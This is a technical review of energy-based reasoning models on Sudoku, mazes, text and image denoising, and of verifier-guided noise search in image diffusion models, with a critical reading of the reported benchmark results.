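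EqR also keeps improving far beyond its training depth of 16 iterations. On a subset of Sudoku-Extreme, it solved 84.3% of the puzzles with 16 iterations, 90.9% with 64, 94.6% with 256 and 96.1% with 1,024. Accuracy can therefore rise with more steps even without an explicit energy. On the full benchmark, EqR with 64 iterations solved 93.0% from one start and 99.8% with 128 random starts. EBR needs only three samples to reach 99.85%.

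Chen and colleagues report that EqR uses up to 345 times as much computation as EBR. For that figure, they compared an EBR that stops early with an EqR that runs all 128 starts for all 64 iterations. Huang and colleagues also trained a halting rule for EqR, which reduced the number of iterations by a factor of 5.8 and lowered accuracy on the subset by half a point. With that rule, EqR would still use about 60 times as much computation as EBR.

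The residual is zero at every fixed point, right or wrong, so it can't rank two answers that have both converged, whereas an energy could. Recurrent reasoners do settle at wrong fixed points. With the ordinary TRM, Huang and colleagues found that choosing the run with the smallest residual could do worse than a majority vote among the runs. After they changed the training, choosing the smallest residual did better than voting because fewer wrong fixed points remained. They describe the residual as a learned proxy that is only as reliable as the training made it, and the same is true of an energy.

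By running many random starts on 256 Sudokus, they also identified four situations in which extra computation has different effects:

| Where the runs can settle | More iterations | More starts |
|---|---|---|
| Only at wrong answers | No help | No help |
| At both right and wrong answers | Help only runs already heading to the right one | Help most |
| At the right answer, from few starting points | Help weakly attracted runs to settle | Help, within limits |
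| At the right answer, from most starting points | Help reliably | Help a little |

Restarts also help only if each run is long enough. In EqR, additional starts were not useful when runs had fewer than about four iterations.

### Mazes and the choice of measure

On Maze-Hard, a set of 30 × 30 mazes, EBR solves 87.4% with one sample and 88.3% when it uses energy to pick the best of five. Using five samples removed only about 7% of the errors, compared with about 83% on Sudoku, even though there was far more room for improvement on Maze-Hard.

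Part of the explanation is that most of these mazes have many equally short paths, but the benchmark accepts only the one that a particular search program would find, using a fixed order of preference among directions. When Chen and colleagues accepted any shortest path, accuracy rose to 94.1% with one sample and 94.8% with five, so about half of the apparent errors were valid answers. But selection still fixed only about one in eight of the real errors.

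They don't report oracle selection for mazes, so it is unclear whether the five samples rarely included a shortest path or the energy failed to pick it out. They suggest that 1,000 training mazes may be too few, but did not test other numbers.

The maze experiments also revealed the clearest fault in an EBR energy. The energy sums a contribution from each cell, and in the first design these contributions could be negative. The network learned negative values for cells on the path, so a longer detour could have a lower energy than the shortest route. Chen and colleagues fixed this by forcing every contribution to be positive or zero, after which path cells contributed more energy than open ones. Sudoku could not have revealed this fault, because every completed board has the same number of cells.

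### Adding energies and searching with populations

The benchmarks so far use puzzles of a fixed size. In *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, Oarga and Du (2025) build energies for larger problems by adding up the energies of smaller ones. For the eight-queens problem, they train a network on single rows of a solved board, then apply it to every row, column and diagonal and sum the results. For 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, they train on one condition at a time.

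The summed energy has many more local minima than its component energies, and ordinary descent gets stuck in them. On a 4 × 4 board, Langevin dynamics found a valid arrangement in 5 of 100 attempts, or 8 with a Metropolis–Hastings test added. A standard denoising run succeeded in 12. Parallel energy minimisation, which repeatedly copies low-energy candidates and drops the others, succeeded in 99 with a population of eight. If the denoising run used a single candidate, eight independent runs would include a valid board about 64% of the time. The larger population would then account for much of the gain, and the copying for a good part of the rest.

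On the full 8 × 8 board, Oarga and Du increased the population from 8 to 1,024 candidates. The same budget could instead be spent repeating the eight-candidate search and having a program check each board against the rules. Because the problem is the same each time, one can calculate how often this would succeed from the 9% success rate of a single search.

| Candidates in total | One large population | Repeated searches with eight candidates (calculated) |
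|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9% | 9% |
| 64 | 34% | 53% |
| 128 | 87% | 78% |
| 256 | 89% | 95% |
| 512 | 92% | over 99% |
| 1,024 | 97% | over 99.9% |

The 9% comes from only 100 attempts, so the calculated values for 64 to 256 candidates are rough. The conclusion is safer at 1,024, since even a true rate of 5% would give a success rate over 99%. The large population does improve steadily, but at large budgets restarting with a rule-checker would do at least as well, probably because copying makes the candidates alike. In Oarga and Du's crossword example, all eight candidates end as the same grid.

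Large candidate populations help more on 3-SAT. On problems with 20 variables, the number solved out of 100 rose from 30 with eight candidates to 70 with 64 and 91 with 1,024. With 50 variables, it rose from 2 to 7 to 43 over the same candidate counts, and was still rising at the largest population.

Improving the energy had an effect of similar size. Summed energies can give invalid answers a low value, and Oarga and Du reduced this error by training the sum further on complete solutions. Without this further training, their method solved 57 of the smaller problems using 1,024 candidates. With it, the method solved 70 using 64 candidates, so the training helped more than a sixteenfold increase in candidates.

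The contrastive loss matters even more here than in IRED, because the population method uses the energy to choose which candidates to keep. Without the contrastive loss, a population of 1,024 solved the eight-queens problem in 6 of 100 attempts instead of 97.

### An energy that counts broken rules

Hoover and colleagues retrained the other models in order to compare them with a much simpler one. Their Compact Reasoning Associative Memory (CRAM) is a trainable version of an energy that John Hopfield and David Tank designed by hand in the 1980s. For a completed board, it is a sum of learned costs, mostly for pairs of cells:

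E = Σ K_ij(y_i, y_j) + Σ B_i(y_i)

K_ij is the energy term for having the values y_i and y_j in cells i and j, and B_i is the energy term for cell i alone. Training uses a solved puzzle. For each blank cell in turn, it keeps all the other cells filled in correctly and lowers the energy of the right value relative to the alternatives. Training never runs a search, and on Sudoku it takes 42 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

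In every training run, the model learned the rules of Sudoku, penalizing equal digits in all 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, and nothing else. The energy of a board therefore measures how many rules it breaks, and every valid board has an energy close to zero. The search stops when the energy falls to the level of the training solutions, which is a much stronger stopping rule than waiting for a small gradient.

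The search runs four noisy chains, each starting from a random board. Each move picks a cell that conflicts with others and draws a new digit for it, with lower-energy digits more likely. The noise falls gradually over about half a million moves, then returns to its starting level so that stuck chains can move again.

CRAM solved 99.996% of the test puzzles. In 1.24 million searches, it never stopped at a wrong board and failed only 51 times, each time because the budget ran out. With such an energy, more search can only help. CRAM matched EBR's best accuracy with 282 times less computation. Its median effort grew 22-fold from the easiest puzzles to the hardest, while EBR's hardly changed.

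An energy function with one hand-set penalty, added for each pair of equal digits that breaks a rule, solves every Sudoku in the test set. Hoover and colleagues therefore warn that high accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme shows that any such model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells, and is weak evidence that the same method would scale to harder reasoning. Without extra machinery, CRAM solves none of the Maze-Hard mazes, where the right choice depends on distances that cannot be read from any one pair of cells.

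CRAM's success on Maze-Unique, a set of mazes with only one valid path each, depends on how it searches. It starts with every open cell marked as part of the path and, without any noise, switches off one dead end after another until only the path is left. This solved all 1,000 test mazes in at most 290 moves each. Yet in every maze that Hoover and colleagues checked during development, an empty board had a lower energy than the solution. The training had compared each solution only with boards that differ in one cell, and the empty board differs in many more. The short, noiseless descent stops at the correct path before reaching the empty board, while an exact solver that minimized the energy would return a maze with no path.

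## Energy-based transformers for text and images

Ordinary text and photographs lack the fixed rules and single right answer of a Sudoku. The main attempt to use descent on such data is the energy-based transformer (EBT), which Gladstone and colleagues described in a preprint in July 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The conference abstract includes the same main figures as the preprint: up to 35% faster scaling in training, a 29% gain from extra inference compute, and image denoising with 99% fewer forward passes. In the preprint's abstract, Gladstone and colleagues wrote that EBTs improve 29% more than the Transformer++, but they now write "up to 29%". Since the Transformer++ gains nothing from extra computation, both phrases describe the same gain, but the newer one makes clear that 29% is a maximum.

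### Training through two or three steps

An ordinary language model outputs a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. In an EBT, this list of probabilities is the candidate answer. The program starts with random numbers, turns them into probabilities, and averages the tokens' vectors using those probabilities as weights. The transformer takes this average together with the preceding text and outputs one energy. A descent step then changes the list to lower the energy. Every position in the text has its own candidate and energy, so the program can update all the candidates in parallel.

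After the last step, training compares the final probabilities with the actual next token, using the standard loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token. The program then has to work out how the network's weights θ affected the result. With one step, this is

y₁ = y₀ − α ∇E(x, y₀; θ)

∂L/∂θ = −α ∂/∂θ [ v · ∇E(x, y₀; θ) ], with v = ∂L/∂y₁ held fixed

The second line differentiates a gradient, so it involves second derivatives of the energy. Training needs only the product of their matrix with the vector v, which takes about as much compute as an ordinary gradient, whereas the full matrix would be far too large to compute. Each additional descent step makes the chain of derivatives longer and training less stable. Gladstone and colleagues could not train with more than two or three steps, so a longer descent at inference runs for more steps than any single descent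 in training.

Three training techniques prepare the energy for longer runs. A replay buffer stores candidates from earlier descents and restarts some runs from them, which exposes the network to candidates that have already descended for more than three steps. Random noise in each step makes the descent explore regions away from the direct path. Training also varies the step size and the number of steps at random, so that the energy does not fit only one schedule.

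The paper describes a "System 1" EBT, tuned for stable training, and a "System 2" EBT, tuned to benefit from extra computation. System 1 models use none of the three techniques. They also receive the step number as an input, so their energy landscape changes from step to step. Many of the training-speed results come from System 1 models, while the text experiments with extra inference compute use System 2 models, so the two headline figures, 35% and 29%, largely describe different models. In a direct comparison, System 2 models improved at least as fast during training but had a higher loss at the same amount of training. Some of their gain from extra inference compute therefore only makes up for that higher loss.

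In a blog post, *Energy-based Transformers*, Innocenti (2025) was surprised that such complicated models could be trained at all, and judged that they needed considerable tuning and regularisation. The paper itself supports this view, advising users to get a System 1 model working first and then change the settings gradually, because the techniques that help longer descent can make training unstable.

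### The 29% gain on unfamiliar text

The models in the text experiments are tiny. According to *Transformers Energized*, the EBT has 44 million parameters, most of which must be token vectors, since the transformer itself has about 6 million. Gladstone and colleagues trained it on roughly 33 billion tokens of web text and tested it on four other kinds of text: school maths problems (GSM8K), reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD), elementary maths questions, and Dyck languages, which test whether a model can close brackets in the right order. Models this small rarely answer such questions correctly, so the team measured perplexity.

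Taking more descent steps and choosing the lowest-energy candidate for each token together improved perplexity by up to 29%. The paper's text omits the number of steps and candidates used. The number of forward passes appears only on a plot axis, so the gain is hard to compare with gains from other uses of the same compute.

If perplexity fell by 29%, the average loss fell by 0.34, and the model gave the right token about 1.4 times as much probability as before. This is a substantial improvement in prediction, but it does not show that the model solved more maths problems, because nobody scored its answers.

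The starting points also matter. This table shows the perplexities (lower is better) of an EBT and a Transformer++ of the same size, trained on the same data. The last column is the EBT's perplexity on each text divided by its perplexity on held-out training text.

| Text | Transformer++ | EBT | EBT, relative to training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training text | 31.4 | 33.4 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | 49.6 | 43.3 | 1.3 |
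| SQuAD | 52.3 | 53.1 | 1.6 |
| Elementary maths | 79.8 | 72.6 | 2.2 |
| Dyck languages | 131.5 | 125.3 | 3.7 |

The EBT is worse on the training text but 5% to 13% better on three of the four others. The comparison holds model size and data equal, but not training compute. In a critical blog post, *Energy-Based Transformers*, Rudraraju (2026) misreads the table and counts GSM8K as a defeat for the EBT.

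Gladstone and colleagues use the ratio in the last column to measure how unfamiliar a text is. Across these five texts, the gain from extra computation rises roughly linearly with the ratio. They conclude that extra computation matters most for data unlike the training data, and compare this with how people reason deliberately when a task is new.

The trend rests on only five points, and the ratio measures a text's difficulty as well as its unfamiliarity. A familiar kind of text would have a high ratio if it were full of unpredictable names. Measuring improvement as a percentage of perplexity also makes the slope steeper. If extra computation removed exactly 7% of the loss on every text, perplexity would improve by 22% on the training text and by 29% on the Dyck languages. Reporting the change in loss for each text would show how much of the trend remains without this effect.

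### What the training techniques contribute

An ablation on the Dyck languages removes the techniques one at a time and measures the percentage improvement in perplexity from extra computation at inference.

| Training | Longer descent | Longer descent and selection |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Fixed step size | −1.47 | 0.19 |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| No noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
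| No replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |

When training uses a fixed step size, extra inference computation barely helps, and longer descent alone makes predictions slightly worse. When training uses a fixed number of steps, longer descent does not help, although selection still does. Whether a model benefits from more steps therefore depends on how it was trained, and an energy function alone does not guarantee a benefit. Anyone testing a trained energy model should check whether training varied these settings before expecting more steps to improve its predictions.

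The last two rows are less favourable to the full recipe. The model trained without noise gains 17.2% from longer descent, more than twice what the full recipe gains from it. Selection adds nothing for this model, probably because descents from different random starts end at almost the same prediction. With selection, the full recipe gains 18.7%, but it has to run at least two descents per token, which at least doubles the computation. The model trained without noise may therefore be the better choice for a user with a limited compute budget. Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between performance and compute.

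The replay buffer has a similar effect. Removing it doubles the gain from longer descent, but reduces the gain by less than one point when selection is included. All the experiments used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance, but the collapse without random step sizes is too large for that.

Each percentage is relative to that model's own starting perplexity, which the ablation does not give, so the rows do not show which model ends up predicting best. The absolute perplexity is also poor. An 18.7% improvement on the 125.3 in the earlier table would bring it down to about 102, equivalent to a uniform guess among 102 tokens, on a task that mainly requires choosing among a few kinds of bracket.

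### When ten candidates do worse than two

The most important result for anyone planning to use selection is in the paper's appendix, where Gladstone and colleagues compared the best of ten candidates with the best of two on held-out training text at different stages of training. Early in training, the eight extra candidates hardly helped and sometimes made the predictions worse.

This is exploitation, and it appeared with only ten candidates and no external verifier. Gladstone and colleagues think the likely cause is an adversarial sample, their name for a false minimum. This explanation fits the result, but they did not test it, for example by plotting each candidate's energy against its loss.

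Perplexity is particularly sensitive to such candidates. A typical prediction on this text gives the right token a probability of about one in 33. Suppose selection picks a false minimum for one token in a hundred, and this false minimum gives the right token a probability of one in a million. The average loss then rises by 0.10 and perplexity by 11%, which is enough to cancel a moderate gain on the other 99 tokens.

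With more training data, the reversals became rarer and the advantage of ten candidates over two grew. The main text of the paper concludes from this that combining the verifier and the generator in one network resolves the adversarial problems that arise when the two are separate. The appendix supports only the weaker claim that the problem lessened for pools of ten candidates.

A larger pool of candidates could bring the problem back. If 2% of candidates are false minima, 4% of pools of two contain at least one, as do 18% of pools of ten. If further training reduced the share to 0.2%, only 2% of pools of ten would contain one and the problem would seem solved, but 18% of pools of a hundred would still be affected. The comparison in the appendix stops at ten candidates, so it can't show whether false minima have disappeared or only become rarer. A useful test would increase the number of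 candidates at each stage of training until the loss began to rise, and record whether that turning point keeps moving as training continues.

In another experiment, on the Dyck languages, the benefit of choosing among five candidates rose during training from 4–8% to 10–14%. Gladstone and colleagues report that they did not see this trend on the other benchmarks, possibly because perplexity is not an entirely linear measure.

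### Denoising photographs

For images, Gladstone and colleagues trained an EBT and a diffusion transformer (DiT), a standard network for image generation, to remove noise from photographs of 128 × 128 pixels. Training used noise from 10% of the way along a diffusion schedule. The test used the same level and a higher, unfamiliar one, 20% of the way along. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the mean squared error (MSE) over the pixels falls:

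PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

At the familiar noise level, the EBT reached 27.25 decibels and the DiT reached 26.58. At the higher level, the EBT reached 23.29 and the DiT 19.56, so the EBT's squared error was 58% lower. The EBT used three forward passes, compared with the DiT's 300. Including its backward passes, the EBT still used 33 to 50 times less computation.

The image results are strong evidence that the EBT denoises efficiently, but weak evidence about scaling. The EBT's three passes are one on the noisy image and two more on its own output. At the higher noise level, both models did best with two repetitions, so the gains ended at three passes. The results therefore show a steep gain over a very short range of compute budgets, but not what a descent of thirty or three hundred steps would do.

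The measure may also favour the EBT. Many clean photographs are compatible with one noisy version. If their pixels vary around the average with variance V, outputting the average gives an expected squared error of V, while outputting a randomly drawn compatible photograph gives 2V, which is 3 decibels worse. Training with a squared-error loss, as the EBT does, pushes a model towards the average, whereas a diffusion sampler is designed to produce one plausible picture. This could explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, since Gladstone and colleagues also found the EBT's pictures less blurry than the DiT's. An ordinary transformer trained with the same squared-error loss to remove the noise in one pass would have been a more informative baseline.

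### From small models to foundation models

Gladstone and colleagues expect EBTs to perform significantly better than the Transformer++ at the scale of modern foundation models, with a thousand times more data and models a thousand times larger, which means about a million times more training compute. Their models had at most 800 million parameters, and no training run exceeded 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 1,300 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They say that neither training nor inference has been tested at foundation-model scale.

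The training costs reported in *Transformers Energized*, ten times the FLOPs for equal perplexity but 3% faster improvement, make the forecast look doubtful. Suppose that perplexity falls as a power of compute for both designs and that the EBT's exponent is larger by a fraction g. If a transformer needs C FLOPs to reach some perplexity and the EBT needs 10C, the two curves meet at

C × 10^((1 + g)/g)

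With g = 0.03, the EBT would need another 34 powers of ten in compute to catch up, which is infeasible. It would need 12 with g = 0.09 and nearly four even with g = 0.35. The 35% figure is the largest advantage across several axes. Gladstone and colleagues describe the advantage in FLOPs and parameters as slight, and found the large ones for data and batch size. An EBT might therefore be attractive when data are scarce and compute is plentiful, but these curves give no reason to expect that it will become the model that needs less compute to reach a given perplexity.

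The forecast for inference has even less support. The appendix extrapolates the growing benefit of choosing among five candidates to 15 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Llama 3, Meta's large language model. That is about 460 times the data used in the measurements, and the trend appeared on only one benchmark. A better-trained model also makes fewer errors, which leaves fewer for selection to correct.

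There is little independent evidence on EBTs. Rudraraju reported in May 2026, ten months after the preprint, that no other laboratory had published a replication of the scaling result. *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) presents another language model that moves tokens across an energy landscape. That model slightly modifies the standard GPT design and defines energy in its own way, so its results neither confirm nor contradict those for EBTs.

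Gladstone and colleagues do not compare the EBT with an ordinary transformer on text at equal inference compute. Rudraraju suggests a transformer could spend that compute on a wider search or longer written reasoning. Gladstone and colleagues also do not test a version of the EBT that updates its candidate directly, without an energy. Removing the energy from an Energy-Based Reasoner sharply lowered its accuracy on Sudoku, but no such result exists for text, so repeated refinement alone might explain part of the 29%.

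### Blurred pictures when many answers are valid

Gladstone and colleagues also tried to generate pictures from captions, but the EBT produced blurred images resembling the training data instead of sharp new ones. That data contained hundreds of different photographs with captions like "giraffe with a long neck".

The training objective explains why. Suppose a caption has two equally common valid answers, −1 and +1. Training starts the descent from random noise and penalises the squared distance between its endpoint and the answer in the current example. The noise contains no information about which answer that is. An endpoint of −1 has an average penalty of 2, because the penalty is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. An endpoint of 0 is never right, but its penalty is always 1. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the descent ends at 0, the average of the two answers, wherever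 it starts.

An energy with its minimum at 0 has model error, because the answer with the lowest energy is wrong. Taking more steps, or choosing the lowest-energy candidate from many, only brings the result closer to the blur. This problem does not arise in the same form in the text experiments, because the candidate is a list of probabilities and can give two valid next words a probability of one half each.

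Gladstone and colleagues don't consider the blurring a fundamental limitation of EBTs and suggest giving the model more information to condition on, which would help if that information singled out one answer. Another remedy is to change the training objective so that it no longer compares the endpoint with one particular picture.

### A transformer energy model that generates sharp images

In October 2026, two members of the EBT team took this second route with a colleague. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, train a Transformer Energy-Based Model (TEM) by contrast. The program encodes a real photograph into a compact array of numbers z⁺ and runs 40 noisy descent steps to produce an artificial one, z⁻. It then adjusts the weights to lower the first energy and raise the second:

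contrastive loss = E(z⁺) − E(z⁻) + λ( E(z⁺)² + E(z⁻)² )

The squared terms stop the energies from drifting to extreme values. The loss does not require z⁻ to resemble the particular photograph z⁺, so a descent can end at any realistic picture without a penalty.

Three additions matter for quality. First, the network computes an energy at three depths and adds them up. Second, an extra term pushes the sampler toward low energies while keeping its outputs varied. Third, the network's internal features for real photographs are aligned with those of an existing vision model. In a smaller TEM, this alignment lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 42.8 to 19.9. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Aligning the features for generated images as well removed most of the benefit, giving an FID of 36.6.

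Lee and colleagues usually run 60 steps at inference, 20 more than in training. This table shows how the extra steps affect the largest model (609 million parameters) on 256 × 256-pixel ImageNet images. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover.

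| Steps | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.63 | 106.0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3.82 | 176.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 4.72 | 221.1 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 60 halves the FID. The Inception Score keeps rising beyond 60 steps as individual images become sharper and more typical of their class. Recall falls from the first step beyond 40 as the images become less varied, and by 80 steps this loss of variety affects the FID more than the sharper detail does.

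The sampler's settings make this loss of variety predictable. Each step is

z ← z − η ∇E(z) + σξ, with η = 500 and σ = 0.05

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. To draw images in proportion to exp(−E), Langevin dynamics would need noise of √(2η), about 32, which is more than 600 times as much. With so little noise, a long run with small steps would draw images in proportion to exp(−2ηE/σ²), or exp(−400,000 E), and end up almost entirely at the lowest energies. The steps here are too large for this formula to be accurate, but it gives the right direction. Raising the step size while keeping the noise fixed should have the same effect as running longer, and Lee and colleagues did find that it sharpened the pictures and reduced variety.

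A picture listed under 60 steps has usually gone through at least 100, because only the first 5,000 runs in the evaluation start from pure noise. Later runs start from stored results of earlier runs, which have already gone through at least 40 steps, and are given a new class label. Sixty steps is a fair estimate of the compute per image when someone generates tens of thousands, since the earlier steps also produced images. But the 60-step result does not measure how good a single picture would be after 60 steps from noise.

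Lee and colleagues include gradients in their FLOP count, at two forward passes per step. On that basis, TEM needs 14.5 trillion FLOPs per image, against 29.7 trillion for a DiT of similar size with 250 denoising steps, and achieves a better FID (3.82 against 9.62). TEM also used less than a quarter of the training compute. Lee and colleagues note that faster samplers could reduce the DiT's inference compute. TEM's advantage at inference therefore depends partly on the choice of 250 steps.

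Most users of diffusion models also apply classifier-free guidance, which makes pictures more typical of their class by comparing the network's outputs with and without the class label. This roughly doubles the computation. With mild guidance, the DiT matches the precision of TEM at 60 steps (0.76) and has higher recall (0.62 against 0.57), with an FID of 3.22. Its pictures are therefore as sharp as TEM's and more varied, but they take about four times as much computation. With stronger guidance, the DiT's FID falls to 2.27, lower than TEM's at any of the three step counts.

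These experiments extend the descent but do not use the energy to choose among finished pictures. The closest evidence on how well the energy ranks images comes from a test of whether it could separate ImageNet photographs from those in four other collections. Averaged across the four collections, a random ImageNet photograph had lower energy than a random outside one in 72% of pairs, compared with 60% for a score derived from the DiT. No experiment has tested whether choosing the lowest-energy picture from a large pool would improve TEM's images or expose false minima, as it did in the less-trained text models.

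## Denoising steps and noise search in image diffusion

The energy-based image model TEM produces less varied images when its descent runs past 60 steps. In an ordinary diffusion model, images mostly stop improving after a few dozen denoising steps. Researchers who want to use more computation have therefore turned to search. They score many images with an external verifier and keep the best, so the search usually relies on the verifier rather than the diffusion model's own energy.

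### Why extra denoising steps stop helping

A deterministic sampler follows a curve from pure noise to a finished picture, given by the differential equation

dx = −σ′(t) σ(t) ∇log p(x; σ(t)) dt

Here σ(t) is the noise level at time t, σ′(t) is its rate of change, and ∇log p is the direction the network estimates. The sampler makes discretisation errors because it follows the curve in finite steps, and approximation errors because it uses an estimate instead of the exact direction. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, attribute the diminishing returns to both kinds of error accumulating.

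Extra steps reduce only the discretisation error. With Heun's method, which runs the network twice per step, doubling the number of steps cuts this error to roughly a quarter. If discretisation and other sources of error each contribute 1 unit at ten steps, the total falls from 2 to 1.25 at twenty steps, 1.06 at forty and 1.02 at eighty, but never below 1.

The gains from more denoising steps level off at different budgets for different models. Ma and colleagues use 250 function evaluations per image for SiT-XL, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, but only 30 for FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Adding steps does not involve choosing among candidate images, so there is no verifier score to exploit.

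### Three ways to search for a better starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the finished picture. Some noises lead to better pictures than others, so a program can use compute to search for a good one. Ma and colleagues compare three search procedures.

Random search is best-of-N over independently drawn starting noises.

Zero-order search starts from a single random noise, called the pivot. Each round creates N variations at a fixed distance λ from the pivot, generates an image from each, and scores the images with a verifier. The noise whose image scores highest becomes the new pivot, so the search needs no gradient. Ma and colleagues also tried using the true gradient, which requires differentiating through the verifier and the entire sampler back to the noise, and made each iteration take about three times as much computation. Gradient search converged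 faster at first, but at larger budgets it had no significant advantage over zero-order search for the same computation.

Search over paths selects among partly denoised pictures. The program denoises N starting noises to an intermediate level, makes M copies of each result and adds fresh noise to every copy. It then denoises the copies to slightly below the level they had before the fresh noise was added, scores them and keeps the best N. A verifier trained on clean pictures can't score noisy ones, so the program scores the clean picture that the network predicts from each copy. It repeats the process from the copying step onward until no noise is left, then picks the best of the N finished pictures.

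In the ImageNet experiments, SiT-XL generated 256 × 256-pixel images of a requested class, without classifier-free guidance unless stated otherwise. Each candidate took 50 function evaluations, and the sampler then ran again from the selected noise with 250. Using fewer than 50 evaluations per candidate made the search converge sooner but at a lower quality, while using more than 50 brought little improvement. Random search used up to 256 candidates, which took 12,800 evaluations in addition to the final 250.

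### Verifier hacking on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues first selected images using the evaluation measure itself. For Inception Score, they kept the image that the Inception classifier most confidently assigned to the requested class. FID is computed over a set of images, so they started with 1,024 random images and repeatedly added the candidate batch that brought the set's statistics closest to ImageNet's. Both measures improved substantially as the search budget grew. However, this is oracle selection, so it doesn't show what a realistic verifier would achieve.

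The more realistic verifiers used two existing vision networks, CLIP and DINO. The search kept the candidate picture with the network's highest classification score for the requested class. As the search grew, the Inception Score kept rising, but FID began to get worse past a certain size. Precision kept rising while recall fell, so the pictures looked more real but became less varied. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking.

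It happens because CLIP and DINO score one picture at a time. If close-ups of a dog get higher scores than dogs in a landscape, the program picks a close-up every time, and no individual score reflects the missing landscapes. A calculation shows how FID can improve and then deteriorate under such a rule. For pictures described by a single normally distributed feature, FID is

(m − m_r)² + (s − s_r)²

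where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the generated pictures and m_r and s_r are those of the real ones. Let the real pictures have mean 1 and the generated ones mean 0, both with standard deviation 1, and let the verifier always choose the candidate with the highest value.

| Candidates | Mean after selection | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
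| 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The verifier's score, which is the mean here, keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. With four candidates, the mean almost matches that of the real images, and nearly all of the remaining FID comes from lost variety. With more than four, the mean also exceeds that of the real images.

This matters little to someone who wants one good picture of a dog, but a great deal to someone generating a training set. In either case, the rising Inception Score is weak evidence of better pictures, because it measures the confidence of a third classifier, which will often agree with CLIP and DINO. Ma and colleagues suggest verifiers that judge the whole set of pictures as the more fundamental remedy. Their FID oracle does this, but it requires the reference statistics.

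They also tested a self-supervised verifier that needs no class label. It uses CLIP or DINO features to score how similar the finished picture is to the clean picture that the diffusion model predicts shortly before denoising ends. A high score means that the picture changed little in between. On ImageNet, this similarity correlated strongly with the classification scores, and selecting by it improved the results as inference compute grew. Of these verifiers, it comes closest to a signal from the diffusion model itself, though it still needs an outside network for the features.

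### Staying close to the starting noise

Zero-order search and search over paths both partly reduced the FID problem on ImageNet, while the Inception Score kept rising. Each search stays near its own random starting point, so the final set of images keeps some of the variety of those starting points.

This protection comes from the short range of the search. When Ma and colleagues increased the step size λ, zero-order search reached the highest Inception Score of the settings they tried, but its FID began to worsen above about 1,000 evaluations. How well local search limits exploitation therefore depends on the step size. Adding neighbours made little difference, and four per round seemed to be enough.

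### Four verifiers on text prompts

The text-to-image experiments use FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. Each verifier selects images, and the other verifiers are used to evaluate them. An aesthetic predictor estimates, from the image alone, how people would rate its visual quality. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt. ImageReward is a network trained on human ratings and rankings that cover visual quality and prompt match. The fourth verifier, an ensemble, ranks the candidates by each of these three scores and keeps the one with the best average rank.

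Ma and colleagues used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash as an outside judge to grade each picture out of 100 for accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, consistency and emotional effect. The table shows random search with 2,880 evaluations, enough for 96 candidates per prompt.

| Verifier | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
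| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting for beauty lowered the match with the prompt, and selecting for the match lowered beauty. Both count as exploitation by the definition used here, but the losses were only 2% to 3%, and the Gemini grade rose in every case. Ma and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which fine-tuning a diffusion model on the same two scores could make its output collapse to a single high-scoring type of picture. Selection leaves the network unchanged, so it only returns pictures that the model might have produced anyway. By the best-of-N formula, choosing among 96 candidates shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of only 3.6.

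The ensemble scores below each single verifier on that verifier's own measure, but it gets the best Gemini grade. A candidate that scores well because of one verifier's errors usually gets a middling rank from the other two, which lowers its average. Averaging hurts, however, when one of the verifiers is irrelevant to the task. T2I-CompBench tests whether pictures show the right colours, shapes, textures, positions, numbers and combinations of objects. With 64 candidates per picture, ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories. The aesthetic predictor, which is part of the ensemble, lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583 when used alone, while ImageReward raised it to 0.736.

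With the ensemble, the Gemini grade rose from 84.29 without search to 85.17 with four candidates, 86.42 with 16 and 88.08 with 64. It was 88.18 with 96 candidates, but a sample of one picture for each of 200 prompts is too small to tell a plateau from chance. Most of the gain up to 64 candidates came from originality (up 7.8 points), emotional effect (5.4) and accuracy (4.5). Visual quality rose by 0.6 points and consistency did not rise. If the grades are right, search found pictures that fitted the prompt better and were more interesting, but were not better drawn.

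Local search brought no benefit over random search on these prompts. For all four verifiers, zero-order search and search over paths ended with lower Gemini grades at the same budget, and their scores from the other verifiers were no better overall. The self-supervised verifiers barely helped: choosing among 16 candidates raised ImageReward from 0.97 to at most 1.04, while the aesthetic score fell slightly. An image can settle early in denoising and still not match the prompt.

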